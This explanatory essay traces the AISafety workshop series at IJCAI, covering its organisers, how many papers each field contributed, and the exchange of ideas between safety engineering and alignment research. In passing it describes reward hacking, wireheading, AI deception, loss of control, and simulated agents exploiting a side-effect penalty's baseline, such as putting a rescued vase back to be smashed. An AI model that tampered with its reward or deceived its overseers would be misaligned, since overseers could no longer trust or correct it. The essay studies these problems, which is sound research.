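# The AISafety workshop at IJCAI: how far it joined safety engineering and AI alignment

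## What was the AISafety workshop, and whom was it meant to bring together?

The Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety) was a series of academic meetings about how to keep AI systems from causing harm. It ran six times between 2019 and 2024, each time alongside the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). The organisers wanted to bring together safety engineers, who work on systems such as aircraft, trains and cars; specialists in formal verification, who prove mathematically that software behaves as it should; and researchers in AI alignment and existential risk, who worry that very capable AI systems could pursue goals nobody intended.

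The organisers' aims are easy to establish, but how far they succeeded is harder to judge because nearly all the evidence comes from the calls for papers, prefaces, slides and proceedings they produced.

### A workshop at a general AI conference

IJCAI is both a conference and the non-profit corporation behind it. The conference began in 1969, was held every two years, and, according to IJCAI's history, has been annual since 2016. It covers the whole of AI. *Bremen Takes Center Stage in Global AI Research* (2026), an announcement from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), gives the expected attendance for the 2026 meeting as around 3,000.

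In computer science, conference papers count towards a career much as journal articles do in other fields, and the main programme carries the prestige. For 2026, IJCAI hid authors' names from reviewers, rejected weak papers after two reviews and sent the rest to further reviewers, to whom the authors could reply. An area chair then wrote a recommendation, and a more senior colleague checked it. In 2024 the main conference accepted 15% of submissions, according to DFKI's *Two IML contributions at IJCAI 2024* (2024).

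A workshop is a meeting on one topic, which volunteers propose and run in the days before the main conference programme. IJCAI's *Call for Workshops* for 2025 sets the length at half a day to two days, with a separate fee, and says IJCAI may cancel a workshop if attendance does not cover the costs. Workshops draw far fewer people than the conference. The organisers of the 2024 workshop on explainable AI were pleased with just over 100 registrations (*The IJCAI 2024 Workshop on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is a wrap!*, 2024).

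Reviewing is lighter too. At AISafety, two or three members of a programme committee read each paper, usually knowing who had written it. The organisers took short position papers and one-page proposals for talks as well as full papers. From the second call onwards (AISafety, 2020), they also welcomed papers that IJCAI had rejected. Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2024) reported an acceptance rate of 72% for the last edition in *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)*. Acceptance at AISafety therefore shows that a committee interested in safety thought a paper worth discussing, but it is weak evidence that mainstream AI researchers endorsed the paper's argument.

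The papers appeared on CEUR-WS, a free online series for workshop proceedings. By the 2023 call, AISafety (2023), authors could present a paper and keep it out of the proceedings, so the proceedings may not include everything people presented. Authors can have good reason to do this, because IJCAI's main track does not accept work that has already appeared in formal proceedings, and its 2026 rules treat a serial number like the one CEUR-WS has as a sign of formal publication.

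Largely the same people ran AISafety and its sister workshop, SafeAI, which was held at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). SafeAI first met about six months before AISafety, on 27 January 2019 in Honolulu (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2019, *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019*).

### What each community means by "safe"

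Safety engineers consider a system safe when the remaining risk is acceptable for a stated use in stated surroundings. They list the hazards (a car brakes too late for a pedestrian), estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and add measures to reduce them. They then write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its stated use. The evidence consists of test results, failure records, analyses of what happens when a component breaks, and compliance with standards such as ISO 26262 for road vehicles. A regulator or outside assessor often has to agree. The field has its own journals and conferences, including SAFECOMP, which covers the safety of computer systems. SAFECOMP has a workshop on AI, the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering. The topics in its call, WAISE (2019), include certification, safety by design and monitoring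 a system while it runs.

Formal verification sets a narrower and stricter test. A program or neural network passes if a proof shows that a stated property holds for every input in a given range. For a network that labels images, a typical property is that no small change to an image x₀ alters its label:

for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, label(x) = label(x₀)

Here ‖x − x₀‖ measures how far the altered image is from the original, and ε is the largest change under consideration. A correct proof rules out failures that a million test images could miss, but it covers only the property someone specified, so a guarantee about small pixel changes does not extend to fog. Verification researchers publish mainly at conferences on logic and program analysis, such as Computer Aided Verification, and increasingly at AI venues. SafeAI's *Program* (2022), for example, includes a special session for EnnCore,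 a project on guaranteeing the safety, transparency and robustness of neural networks.

Alignment researchers ask whether a system pursues the goals its designers or users intend, and whether people could still correct it if it did not. A system can fail this test while running without any fault in the engineer's sense. For example, an agent rewarded for a high score may raise the score without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. Existential-risk researchers study events that could destroy humanity or its long-term prospects, including loss of control over advanced AI. When AISafety began, the systems that worried them most did not exist, so they had no failure records to count. They relied on conceptual arguments, mathematical models of idealised agents, and experiments that used present-day systems as stand-ins for future ones. Their work appears at machine-learning conferences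 such as NeurIPS and ICML, but also as preprints and on web forums, often without formal peer review.

Of the groups involved, the engineers and the alignment researchers had the least in common. A safety case starts from a system's stated use, but much alignment research concerns general systems with no fixed use, and it is not obvious where a conventional hazard analysis of those systems would begin.

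### What the organisers wanted

The organisers opened their first call for papers, AISafety (2019), by criticising traditional engineering, whose "technical foundations and assumptions" they considered inadequate for systems in which machine learning acts on the physical world with growing autonomy. They did not specify which assumptions they meant, but the usual argument is that an engineer can write down what a conventional component must do, trace each requirement to particular lines of code, and test the code against it. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples, so no line of code corresponds to a requirement such as recognising pedestrians. Nor does anyone have a complete, checkable definition of "pedestrian" to test the network against.

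That criticism gave the three communities a common problem. Alignment research also starts from the difficulty of writing down what a system should do, and a verifier cannot prove a property that nobody has stated. The organisers also asked for attention to how the safety problems of present-day AI connect to research on more capable systems, up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The criticism and the request stayed in every call up to the last.

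The list of topics mixed terms from safety engineering and alignment research without sorting them, perhaps deliberately. "Safety standards and certification" appeared near "corrigibility", which means that a system lets people correct it or switch it off. The list also included "V&V" (verification and validation, the engineer's checks that a system meets its specification and that the specification meets the need) and "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems whose work people cannot check in full. About seven of the eighteen topics in 2019 came from alignment research.

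Even so, the organisers described the workshop in the language of engineering. In the call for the fourth edition, AISafety (2022), they proposed a new systems engineering perspective that would treat "AI and safety engineering" as a "global whole", alongside ethical and legal issues. The word "alignment" appears in none of the six calls. *AI Safety Landscape* (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2020), an earlier set of slides on the organisers' project of the same name to create a shared map of the field, also describes AI safety as a domain that stretches the limits of safety engineering. On this evidence, alignment researchers were welcome to bring their problems to the workshop, but engineers had framed its approach.

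The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge sponsored the first AISafety. In *SafeAI Workshop* (2019), an account of the first SafeAI, CSER valued such workshops because they "embed safety in the wider field" and give safety research a place to publish. A workshop could give CSER the standing it wanted among mainstream AI researchers without addressing the engineers' complaint about methods, or the reverse.

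By 2024 the workshop's aims had broadened. That year's call, AISafety (2024), added generative AI and large language models, which the organisers said may compromise human values with harmful or untruthful responses. In the preface, Pedroza and colleagues argued that levels of safety, ethical standards and degrees of liability all vary, so designers face trade-offs they cannot settle on technical grounds alone. They wrote that the field must therefore "bridge the short-term with the long-term perspectives" and join ideals to pragmatic solutions, operations to policy, and industry to academia. Almost any programme would serve some item on that list, so the preface is a poor standard for judging the workshop. Contact between the communities is a harder test, and closer to what the organisers promised in their topic list from the start.

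### The organisers

The people who headed the committee came from engineering. Huáscar Espinoza, listed first for the first three editions, worked at CEA LIST, a digital-technology institute within France's atomic and alternative energies agency, and later at a European body that funds research on electronic components. Gabriel Pedroza, also of CEA LIST, joined for 2021 and was listed first from 2022. By 2023 Pedroza had moved to Ansys, which makes engineering simulation software.

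John McDermid of the University of York brought the safety-case tradition to the workshop. In 2019 he was still a guest. The entry *AISafety@IJCAI 2019* (2019) in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists the invited talk by McDermid, Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli on a framework for assuring the safety of autonomous systems. He joined the committee for the next edition, together with Mauricio Castillo-Effen of the aerospace company Lockheed Martin, who had already helped to run SafeAI.

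Xiaowei Huang, Xin Cynthia Chen and José Hernández-Orallo served on all six committees. Huang, of the University of Liverpool, works on verifying neural networks. Chen was first at the University of Hong Kong and then at ETH Zurich. Hernández-Orallo, of the Universitat Politècnica de València, studies how to measure the abilities of AI systems.

Two organisers represented the concern with catastrophic risk: Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER at Cambridge, and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology. Ó hÉigeartaigh last appears in the call for the third edition, AISafety (2021), and is missing from the 2022 committee. The organisers gave no reason. Ó hÉigeartaigh had not left the group entirely, since *The AAAI-22 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Pedroza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2022) still lists him among the organisers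 of SafeAI that February. At AISafety, Mallah was now the only organiser whose listed employer works mainly on catastrophic risk. When the organisers split their committee in 2023, Mallah joined the steering committee with McDermid, Espinoza, Castillo-Effen and Hernández-Orallo. The smaller organising committee then had no member from an existential-risk institute.

None of the committees included anyone from OpenAI, DeepMind or another company that built frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. The companies that took part worked in aerospace, defence and engineering software.

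### The six editions

The dates and places below come from the calls for papers and dblp's *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety)* for 2019 to 2023, and from Pedroza and colleagues for 2024.

| Edition | Dates | Place | Changes among the organisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 11–12 August 2019 | Macao | First committee, with Espinoza at its head |
| 2020 | January 2021 | Online, instead of Yokohama | McDermid and Castillo-Effen join; Han Yu and Freddy Lécué leave |
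| 2021 | 19–20 August 2021 | Online | Pedroza joins |
| 2022 | 24–25 July 2022 | Vienna | Ó hÉigeartaigh leaves; Pedroza heads the list |
| 2023 | 21–22 August 2023 | Macao, jointly with Safe Reinforcement Learning | Andreas Theodorou and Nikolaos Matragkas join |
| 2024 | 4 August 2024 | Jeju, South Korea | Fabio Arnez joins; Matragkas leaves |

The second edition was due to meet in Yokohama in July 2020, but the pandemic delayed the whole conference to January 2021 and moved it online. In 2023 AISafety partly merged its event with a workshop on safe reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from rewards. According to Safe RL's *AI Safety* (2023), the two groups agreed on a common programme but kept their own committees, deadlines and reviewing.

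In 2019 the organisers promised "much-needed debate" instead of a series of lectures. Authors gave short pitches, then sat together on a panel that discussed both the individual papers and the questions they shared. The second day was devoted to the Landscape project. By 2024 each session had a chair, presenters with ten minutes each, and a discussant who critically reviewed the session's papers before a debate with the whole room. At SafeAI in 2022, Pedroza and colleagues had warned participants that, with so many perspectives present, any paper could probably be criticised harshly, since its authors had most likely missed some important issue. They still asked participants to offer criticism, in a constructive spirit.

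Assigning discussants to critique papers is sensible in a divided field, because a certification engineer who has to review a paper on reward hacking in public will at least have read it. But Pedroza and colleagues did not name the 2024 discussants, so their preface does not show whether the discussants came from a different community than the authors.

IJCAI (2024) lists AISafety among the workshops for Jeju. The series is not on the lists for the two sites of the 2025 conference, Montreal (IJCAI, 2025) and Guangzhou, the second site (IJCAI, 2025), or on the list for Bremen (IJCAI, 2026).

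## Did the three communities actually meet there?

The three communities partly met at the first three editions, and hardly at all after that. From 2019 to 2021, 15 of AISafety's 54 contributed papers concerned alignment or existential risk. From 2022 to 2024, only one of 36 did. Safety engineers kept coming, but formal verification barely appeared in any year. More than half of the papers belonged to none of the three fields. Most of those dealt with robustness, meaning how well a system performs on inputs that are noisy, unfamiliar or designed to cause errors.

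### Sorting the papers

These counts are based on the titles of contributed papers and posters, and exclude invited talks. A paper counts as alignment or existential risk if its title concerns AGI or a recognised alignment problem, such as specifying a system's goals, keeping it under control or preventing deception. Safety engineering covers system architecture, fault tolerance, hazard and failure analysis, testing, monitoring, assurance and certification. Formal verification covers proofs and the tools for producing them. The last group contains everything else, including privacy, fairness, ethics and law.

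The paper titles for 2019 come from dblp, as do those for 2020 (*AISafety@IJCAI 2020*, 2020), 2021 (*AISafety@IJCAI 2021*, 2021) and 2023 (*AISafety/SafeRL@IJCAI 2023*, 2023). The 2022 titles come from researchr (2022), another bibliography, and the 2024 titles come from the preface by Pedroza and colleagues.

| Edition | Papers | Alignment or existential risk | Safety engineering | Formal verification | Robustness and everything else | Doubtful cases, and where they went |
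|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 | Corrupted rewards, empathic learning (alignment); uncertain perception in autonomous systems (other) |
| 2020 | 16 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 10 | Decision theory (alignment); ethically compliant planning (other) |
| 2021 | 18 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 | Ambiguous communication, human versus machine intelligence (alignment) |
| 2022 | 19 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 13 | Failure conditions of image classifiers (engineering); the CAISAR platform (verification) |
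| 2023 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 6 | "Alignment" with the EU AI Act (other); certified robustness (verification) |
| 2024 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 | Safer object detection (engineering) |
| Total | 90 | 16 | 18 | 3 | 53 | |

Another reader would classify some of these papers differently, but dropping all five doubtful alignment papers still leaves ten in the first three editions and one in the last three. Chance is also unlikely to explain the decline. If the 16 alignment papers were spread at random among the 90, the last three editions would have one or none about once in 650 tries. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because several papers share authors and the dividing line between 2021 and 2022 is easy to pick after seeing the numbers. The fall from eight papers to three in the first year, or the rise to four in the next, means little by itself.

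A bigger weakness is that a paper's title doesn't show which community its writers came from. Xiaowei Huang, the verification researcher on the organising committee, co-wrote a 2021 paper on the reliability of image classifiers and a 2022 paper on hazard analysis. Both count as safety engineering, so the table doesn't show that a verification researcher was working on engineers' problems.

### From eight alignment papers to none

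The alignment papers of 2019 included work by some of the field's best-known researchers. Victoria Krakovna, Shane Legg and colleagues at DeepMind presented a method for penalising side effects, the unwanted changes an agent makes while pursuing its goal. "Conservative Agency", by Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli, also addressed side effects. Another DeepMind paper, led by Tom Everitt, modelled proposals for safe AGI as causal influence diagrams, graphs of what an agent can observe, what it can choose and what it is rewarded for. A further paper classified forms of wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its own reward signal instead of doing its task.

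The same workshop offered engineers a framework for identifying safety violations in autonomous driving, an argument for testing whole systems as well as their AI components, and McDermid's invited paper on assurance, so the two communities were certainly on one programme.

The three communities were mostly in different sessions, though. All four papers in the session on reinforcement learning safety were alignment papers, and none of the three in the session on autonomous vehicles was. Because the authors in each session shared a panel, the panels meant to produce debate largely put alignment researchers with one another. The posters and the general discussion gave the communities other chances to meet, but the timetable did not require them to.

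In 2020 Rachel Freedman was an author of two of the three alignment papers. One, written with Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, concerned a system that infers what people want from their choices but is mistaken about which options they had. The other was about matching kidney donors with patients when people disagree over priorities. The third paper, by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, was about taking money from agents that follow causal decision theory, the view that an agent should judge each action by what it causes. McDermid and Yan Jia were the only contributors to the session on the AI Safety Landscape.

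The contrast was widest in 2021. Roman Yampolskiy presented "Uncontrollability of Artificial Intelligence" and co-wrote a paper with James Miller, Olle Häggström and Stuart Armstrong proposing chess as a testing ground for oracle AI, a system that only answers questions. At the same workshop, Christophe Gabreau and colleagues described ongoing work on standards for certifying AI in aircraft and air-traffic equipment. Another group worked towards a safety case for neural networks running on faulty hardware, and a third used criteria for acceptable risk to structure assurance cases.

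The 18 papers that year covered an unusually wide range of safety research for such a small meeting, but Yampolskiy wrote or co-wrote all four on alignment. Three of those four were posters, while certification had its own session.

In 2022 only one alignment paper remained, a causal account of AI deception in games by Francis Rhys Ward, Francesco Belardinelli and Francesca Toni. AISafety's call for papers that year still listed all the alignment topics from 2019. In 2023 the organisers titled a session "AI Governance and Policy/Value Alignment", but its only published paper was about open-source AI and the EU AI Act, and "alignment" there appears to mean compliance with the law.

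The count of zero alignment papers is less certain for 2023 than for 2024, because AISafety and Safe RL authors could choose whether to publish in the joint proceedings in 2023. Safe RL also had two invited speakers of its own that year, according to its *2nd Safe Reinforcement Learning Workshop @ IJCAI 2023* (2023). For 2024, Pedroza and colleagues listed every accepted paper, and none was on alignment.

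The invited programme in 2024 leaned the same way. Konstantin Dmitriev gave a keynote on aviation rules for machine learning, with a worked example of certification from start to finish. Loïc Cantat gave the other keynote, on the findings of Confiance.ai, a French research programme on engineering trustworthy AI. The only other invited talk, by Yonah Welker, was about disability, AI and policy. Generative AI, the year's newest subject, had a session with two papers. One was about detecting text unlike a model's training data and the other about detecting AI-written text, and neither title concerns a language model's goals.

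### Verification researchers without verification papers

Formal verification was well represented among the people who ran the series. Huang was on the committee, and Alessio Lomuscio of Imperial College London, who works on verifying neural networks and multi-agent systems, was a reviewer in 2024.

Only three of the 90 papers count as verification, and two of those are doubtful. The clear case is the 2021 paper by Christopher Lazarus and Mykel Kochenderfer on binarized neural networks, in which the weights and the neurons' outputs take only two values, usually −1 and +1. They used mixed integer programming, a technique that looks for numbers satisfying a set of linear inequalities when some of the numbers must be whole. To see how a network can fit that form, take a neuron that outputs +1 if w·x + b is positive and −1 if it is negative. Add a variable z that can only be 0 or 1, and a constant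 M larger than w·x + b can ever be in size:

−M(1 − z) ≤ w·x + b ≤ Mz, with output 2z − 1

If z is 1, the inequalities require w·x + b to be at least zero, and the output is +1. If z is 0, they require it to be at most zero, and the output is −1. A verifier writes out every neuron this way, then adds the permitted range of inputs and the opposite of the property to be proved. Any solution is an input on which the network fails. If the solver establishes that no solution exists, the property holds for every input in the range. Each neuron adds another either-or choice, so the work can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

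The 2022 case, CAISAR, is a platform that gives engineers a common way to use several verification tools, so it belongs here although its title mentions only "safety and robustness". The 2023 paper was about certified robustness through smoothing. Such methods add random noise to many copies of an input and combine the model's answers. The resulting guarantee generally holds with high probability rather than certainty, so a strict verifier might not call it a proof.

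A few verification researchers met the other two communities at AISafety, but three papers in six editions are too few to say that their field did. Verification researchers had their own conferences, so they had little need to publish there.

### A small workshop with a long list of reviewers

AISafety was also shrinking. It published between 16 and 20 papers in each of its first four editions, then nine in 2023, even with Safe RL included, and eight in 2024. The organisers received only 11 submissions in 2024, so they had little room to balance the programme through selection and could not have made up for a shortage of alignment submissions.

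The 2024 preface lists 41 reviewers, but at two or three reviews per paper, the 11 submissions needed only 22 to 33 reviews, so some of the people listed probably reviewed nothing. The list is better evidence of who was willing to be associated with the workshop than of who reviewed papers.

Most reviewers came from engineering organisations or from university groups close to them. The list included people from Audi, BMW, Renault, the car-parts maker DENSO, NASA's Ames Research Center, Thales and Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Nobody listed OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic as an employer. A few reviewers had worked on alignment. Francesca Rossi of IBM and Leon Kester of the Dutch research organisation TNO had each co-written a paper on value alignment for the 2019 edition, and John Burden of Cambridge had worked on side effects.

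The sister workshop, SafeAI, once drew its reviewers from a wider circle. *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2021)* (Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2021) lists among them Krakovna, Yampolskiy, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (an alignment institute), and Guy Katz, a leading researcher in neural-network verification. None of these five reviewed for AISafety in 2024.

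### Had alignment researchers moved to SafeAI?

SafeAI was the healthier of the two workshops. *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committee received 48 submissions for the 2023 meeting in Washington and accepted 17 as full papers and 11 as posters. AISafety received less than a quarter as many submissions in 2024. SafeAI had received 44 in 2021, so its size was steady.

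Its invited programme in 2023 was also much closer to what the organisers had promised for both workshops. Russell, Nitzberg and Song-Chun Zhu, who leads an AGI institute in Beijing, held a panel on AGI and alignment, and a second panel covered Confiance.ai. Martin Rothfelder of Siemens spoke on driverless regional trains, and Conitzer spoke on the foundations of cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people.

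That could mean alignment researchers had simply changed venue, as some individuals did. Conitzer and Freedman both wrote for AISafety in 2020, and in 2023 Freedman and Russell had a paper at SafeAI on learning rewards from several teachers.

The paper counts do not support the idea that AISafety's alignment authors generally moved to SafeAI, because SafeAI's alignment numbers also drifted down. By the same sorting rule, alignment accounts for five of the 21 contributed papers in dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2019* (2019), three of 24 in 2021, three of 28 in 2022 and two of 28 in 2023. SafeAI kept a small alignment presence and could still attract famous speakers, but it was not where alignment researchers generally took their new work. Distance also explains little of AISafety's decline, since the workshop had eight alignment papers in Macao in 2019 and none in the proceedings when it met there again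 in 2023.

SafeAI's proceedings also leave out part of its programme. The 2022 programme lists 28 papers and posters, but dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2022* (2022) has only 24 of them. The missing four include a poster by Ben Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen on near-term AI as an existential risk factor and a framework for arguing safety targets in assurance cases, so a count from the proceedings alone would miss work from both sides.

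The same programme names people from different communities in one discussion, which the AISafety papers do not. The SafeAI organisers assigned Bucknall, Burden and the engineer Pedroza to review the papers on safe reinforcement learning, and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute chaired. McDermid chaired another session, where the discussants included Roel Dobbe of TU Delft, who had come to give a talk on system safety. One of the two papers in that session was about legal responsibility for an AI system's side effects, an alignment problem in a form that a safety engineer would recognise.

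## Did the communities exchange ideas, or only share a room?

Some ideas crossed over, mostly from alignment research to safety engineering. In the clearest cases, engineers at the University of York borrowed alignment problems and methods. No comparable case of alignment researchers building on the workshop's engineering papers has come to light, though nobody seems to have traced the citations systematically. The organisers apparently never produced the map planned for the AI Safety Landscape, their most direct attempt at a common language.

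### One broken vase, two kinds of safety

A robot crosses a room by the shortest route and breaks a vase that stands in the way. The example comes from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the DeepMind paper on AISafety's 2019 programme. They wanted the robot to avoid such damage without anyone having to list vases, or everything else it should not break. Their method subtracts a penalty from the robot's reward at every step:

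total reward = r − β · d(s; s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, d measures how much the robot has disturbed its surroundings, and β sets how much that disturbance counts. The current state of the world is s. The baseline, s′, is the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing. Their measure of disturbance, relative reachability, is

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

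The sum runs over every possible state x, and |S| is the number of states. R(s; x) measures how easily the robot can get from s to x. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the robot can reach x and 0 if it cannot, so d is the share of possible states that the robot has made unreachable for itself.

Suppose the robot can be in two places and the vase can be intact or broken, which makes four states. A robot that stands still can reach all four, since it could always break the vase later. Once it has broken the vase, it can no longer reach the two states with an intact one, so d = 2/4 = 0.5. If it goes round the vase, it can still reach all four, so d = 0. If the shortcut is worth an extra 0.1 of reward and β is 1, the robot scores higher by going round.

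With a second vase there are eight states. Breaking one vase makes four of them unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking both makes six unreachable, for a penalty of 0.75. An older measure, which depends only on whether the robot can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so it gives the robot no more reason to avoid breaking two vases than one. Under Krakovna and colleagues' penalty, a robot told to make an omelette will still break eggs if the reward is large enough, because it can't earn the reward any other way.

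Much of the paper is about choosing the baseline. In one simulated test, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. When the researchers used the starting state as the baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would count as a disturbance. They then tried using a world in which the agent had never acted as the baseline. In another test, an agent with this baseline collected its reward for rescuing a vase from the belt, then put the vase back to be smashed, because it would have been smashed if the agent had never acted. Comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step removed both problems.

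McDermid, Jia and Habli, who gave the invited paper on assurance at the same workshop, point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) that the same humanoid robot poses different risks in a care home and in a factory. If the robot breaks a vase in a care home, a frail resident might step on the pieces. In an empty warehouse, the broken vase might not be a hazard at all, because safety engineers have traditionally dealt with physical harm to people and sometimes to the environment.

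The engineers would next ask what could cause the collision, such as a camera that misses the vase or a brake that sticks, and use the answers to set requirements for speed, clearance and backup sensors. They might also add a separate monitor that stops the robot when it breaks a safety rule. *Safety of Artificial Intelligence* (McDermid and Jia, 2020) traces this idea to the 2019 framework. The engineers would then argue in the safety case that the remaining risk is acceptable in that care home.

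Each approach misses something the other handles. Relative reachability counts lost states, so it may not penalize injuring a resident more than breaking a vase. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged that people value some states much more than others, and suggested adding weights. An engineer's ranking of hazards by severity would be an obvious source of weights. They also acknowledged that doing nothing can be harmful. If the driver of a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes and any coffee in it spills anyway, so an agent at the wheel would face no penalty for spilling coffee. Engineers face the same difficulty when they choose a safe fallback state for a system, since a train can stop but an aircraft in flight cannot.

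Hazard analysis depends on someone thinking of the hazard, and that is much harder to do with the general agents the penalty was meant for than with a single robot in one care home.

### The "AI sandwich"

McDermid and Jia tried to fit the two approaches together in their paper for the 2020 workshop. They began by saying that both communities ran regular "AI safety" events, but that attendance was so skewed that the events "don't really act as a meeting of minds". They did not name any event, but McDermid had spoken at the first AISafety workshop and was by then one of its organisers, so the remark is about as close as the record comes to an insider's assessment.

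They proposed a three-layer model, which they called an AI sandwich. In the top layer, safety engineers identify hazards and derive requirements from them. In the middle layer, machine-learning developers train a system to meet those requirements, and deal with alignment problems such as reward hacking. The bottom layer is good software practice, including coding standards and tools that inspect a program without running it. Evidence from the lower two layers goes into the safety case at the top.

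McDermid and Jia's example was a reinforcement-learning system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The treatment includes vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and a sudden large change in dose can be dangerous. They defined the hazard as a change of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute between consecutive treatment steps. In hospital records, doctors had made such a change for 2.6% of patients, while the learned policy would have made one for 35%.

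Part of the cause was that the system's record of the patient's current state included the drugs received but not how far a dose differed from the one before, so nothing guaranteed that it would learn to avoid sudden changes. McDermid and Jia added the change in dose to this record and revised the training objective to penalise large changes. The share of patients affected fell to 7.87%, a large improvement on one hazard but still three times the doctors' rate. The result does not show that patients would recover more often.

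McDermid and Jia took both their diagnosis of the problem and their remedy from outside safety engineering. The diagnosis came from work by Andreea Bobu, Anca Dragan and colleagues on robots that lack the concepts to represent what people want, and the remedy came from a DeepMind research agenda on aligning agents. The penalty has the same basic form as Krakovna's, since both penalize unwanted change. But medical knowledge had already identified the dangerous change, so the engineers did not need a general measure of disturbance.

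This is the best-documented exchange of ideas in the series, though the workshop may not have caused it. John Burden, then a doctoral student at York, co-wrote the original sepsis study with Jia and others. He later studied side effects with two of the organisers, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh. Espinoza and colleagues list the resulting paper in the SafeAI programme for 2021.

The sandwich also shows how far apart the two sides remained. McDermid and Jia used "model alignment" to mean that a system meets its designers' intent, as informed by hazard analysis. They thought AI safety problems arise because narrow systems lack the understanding of real-world objects that AGI would have. Many alignment researchers believe nearly the opposite, that a system could fully understand what people want and still pursue something else, and that greater understanding would make it more dangerous.

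The two communities also differed in the failure rates they accepted. Safety standards may allow no more than one unsafe failure in 10 million operating hours, while machine-learning developers often accept error rates of a few percent. McDermid and Jia answered that the standards apply to whole systems, so redundant components can make up for some of a model's errors, but they admitted that more work was needed.

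### The AI Safety Landscape

The organisers hoped to deal with the lack of common terms more directly through the Landscape, which was meant to set out generally accepted knowledge, covering the subfields of AI safety and the needs, practices and gaps in each. They planned to publish reports from a series of meetings and perhaps turn them into a formal body of knowledge, a reference work that defines what members of a profession should know. Espinoza and colleagues listed three existing efforts to coordinate with: a research map from the Future of Life Institute, York's guidance on assuring autonomous systems, and DeepMind's division of the field into specification, robustness and assurance.

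The first meeting took up the second day of AISafety 2019 in Macao, and McDermid was among the speakers, according to the University of York's *AI Safety 2019*. The second took place on 6 February 2020 at Bloomberg's offices, the day before SafeAI met in New York. By then the participants had in mind an interactive online knowledge base that would show different material to researchers, engineers, regulators, journalists and the public. They had not settled whether it should be a wiki, what its top-level categories should be, whether ethics needed its own, or what each group of users would get out of it.

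Participants also debated whether to include AGI on the map. The argument for including it was that many AGI safety problems, including value alignment, have counterparts in present-day systems. The argument against was that AGI was "still hypothetical" and some of its problems would not appear until systems were much more powerful, so they might matter less to engineers and regulators in the near term. Espinoza and colleagues recorded both arguments, but not who made them or whether the meeting reached a decision.

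The second argument was reasonable for an engineer with a product to certify, but leaving AGI out would have given alignment researchers much less reason to take part. The argument was also soon outdated. Five years later, McDermid, Jia and Habli were writing about how regulators should handle general-purpose models that some people feared might escape human control.

At the end of the New York meeting, people from more than a dozen organisations offered to help. The likely main contributors were York's assurance programme, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and DEEL, a French-Canadian project on dependable machine learning. All three are closer to engineering than to alignment. The organisers promised a specification of the Landscape's form, categories and governance within a couple of months.

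The project then became the Consortium on the Landscape of AI Safety (CLAIS). At the end of SafeAI in February 2021, Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues invited the audience to join it (*The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, 2021). A directory entry, *Consortium on the Landscape of AI Safety (CLAIS)* (2021), gives its aim as a consensus-based online knowledge base covering terminology, technologies, research gaps and the people working on them. The Future of Life Institute's *Richard Mallah* lists him as the consortium's executive director in 2021 but does not mention anything it produced.

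No published CLAIS knowledge base has turned up, though one may have existed on the consortium's website and since disappeared. The shared vocabulary that McDermid and Jia found missing in 2020 was therefore probably still missing when the alignment papers dwindled.

### Who cited whom

McDermid and Jia cited two contributed papers from the 2019 workshop. One was Franz Wotawa's engineering paper on system testing, and the other was a DeepMind paper by Tom Everitt and colleagues on causal influence diagrams. McDermid and Jia thought these diagrams might be "a route to bridging between these communities". Engineers also draw graphs of cause and effect, such as fault trees, which trace how component failures could combine to cause a hazard. With an influence diagram, an engineer could look for hazards that an AI agent has an incentive to cause, which a fault tree would not reveal.

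McDermid and Jia cited the June 2019 preprint of Everitt's paper, not the workshop version. McDermid could have come across the paper in Macao or read it online.

The same uncertainty affects the other well-known alignment papers. Krakovna and colleagues had released theirs in June 2018, more than a year before the workshop, and Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli published a version of "Conservative Agency" at a conference on AI ethics in 2020. AISafety gave these papers an audience, but other researchers could have found them without it. The alignment researchers may also have known the organisers already, since Krakovna had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, Mallah's employer, as the podcast AXRP (2021) notes.

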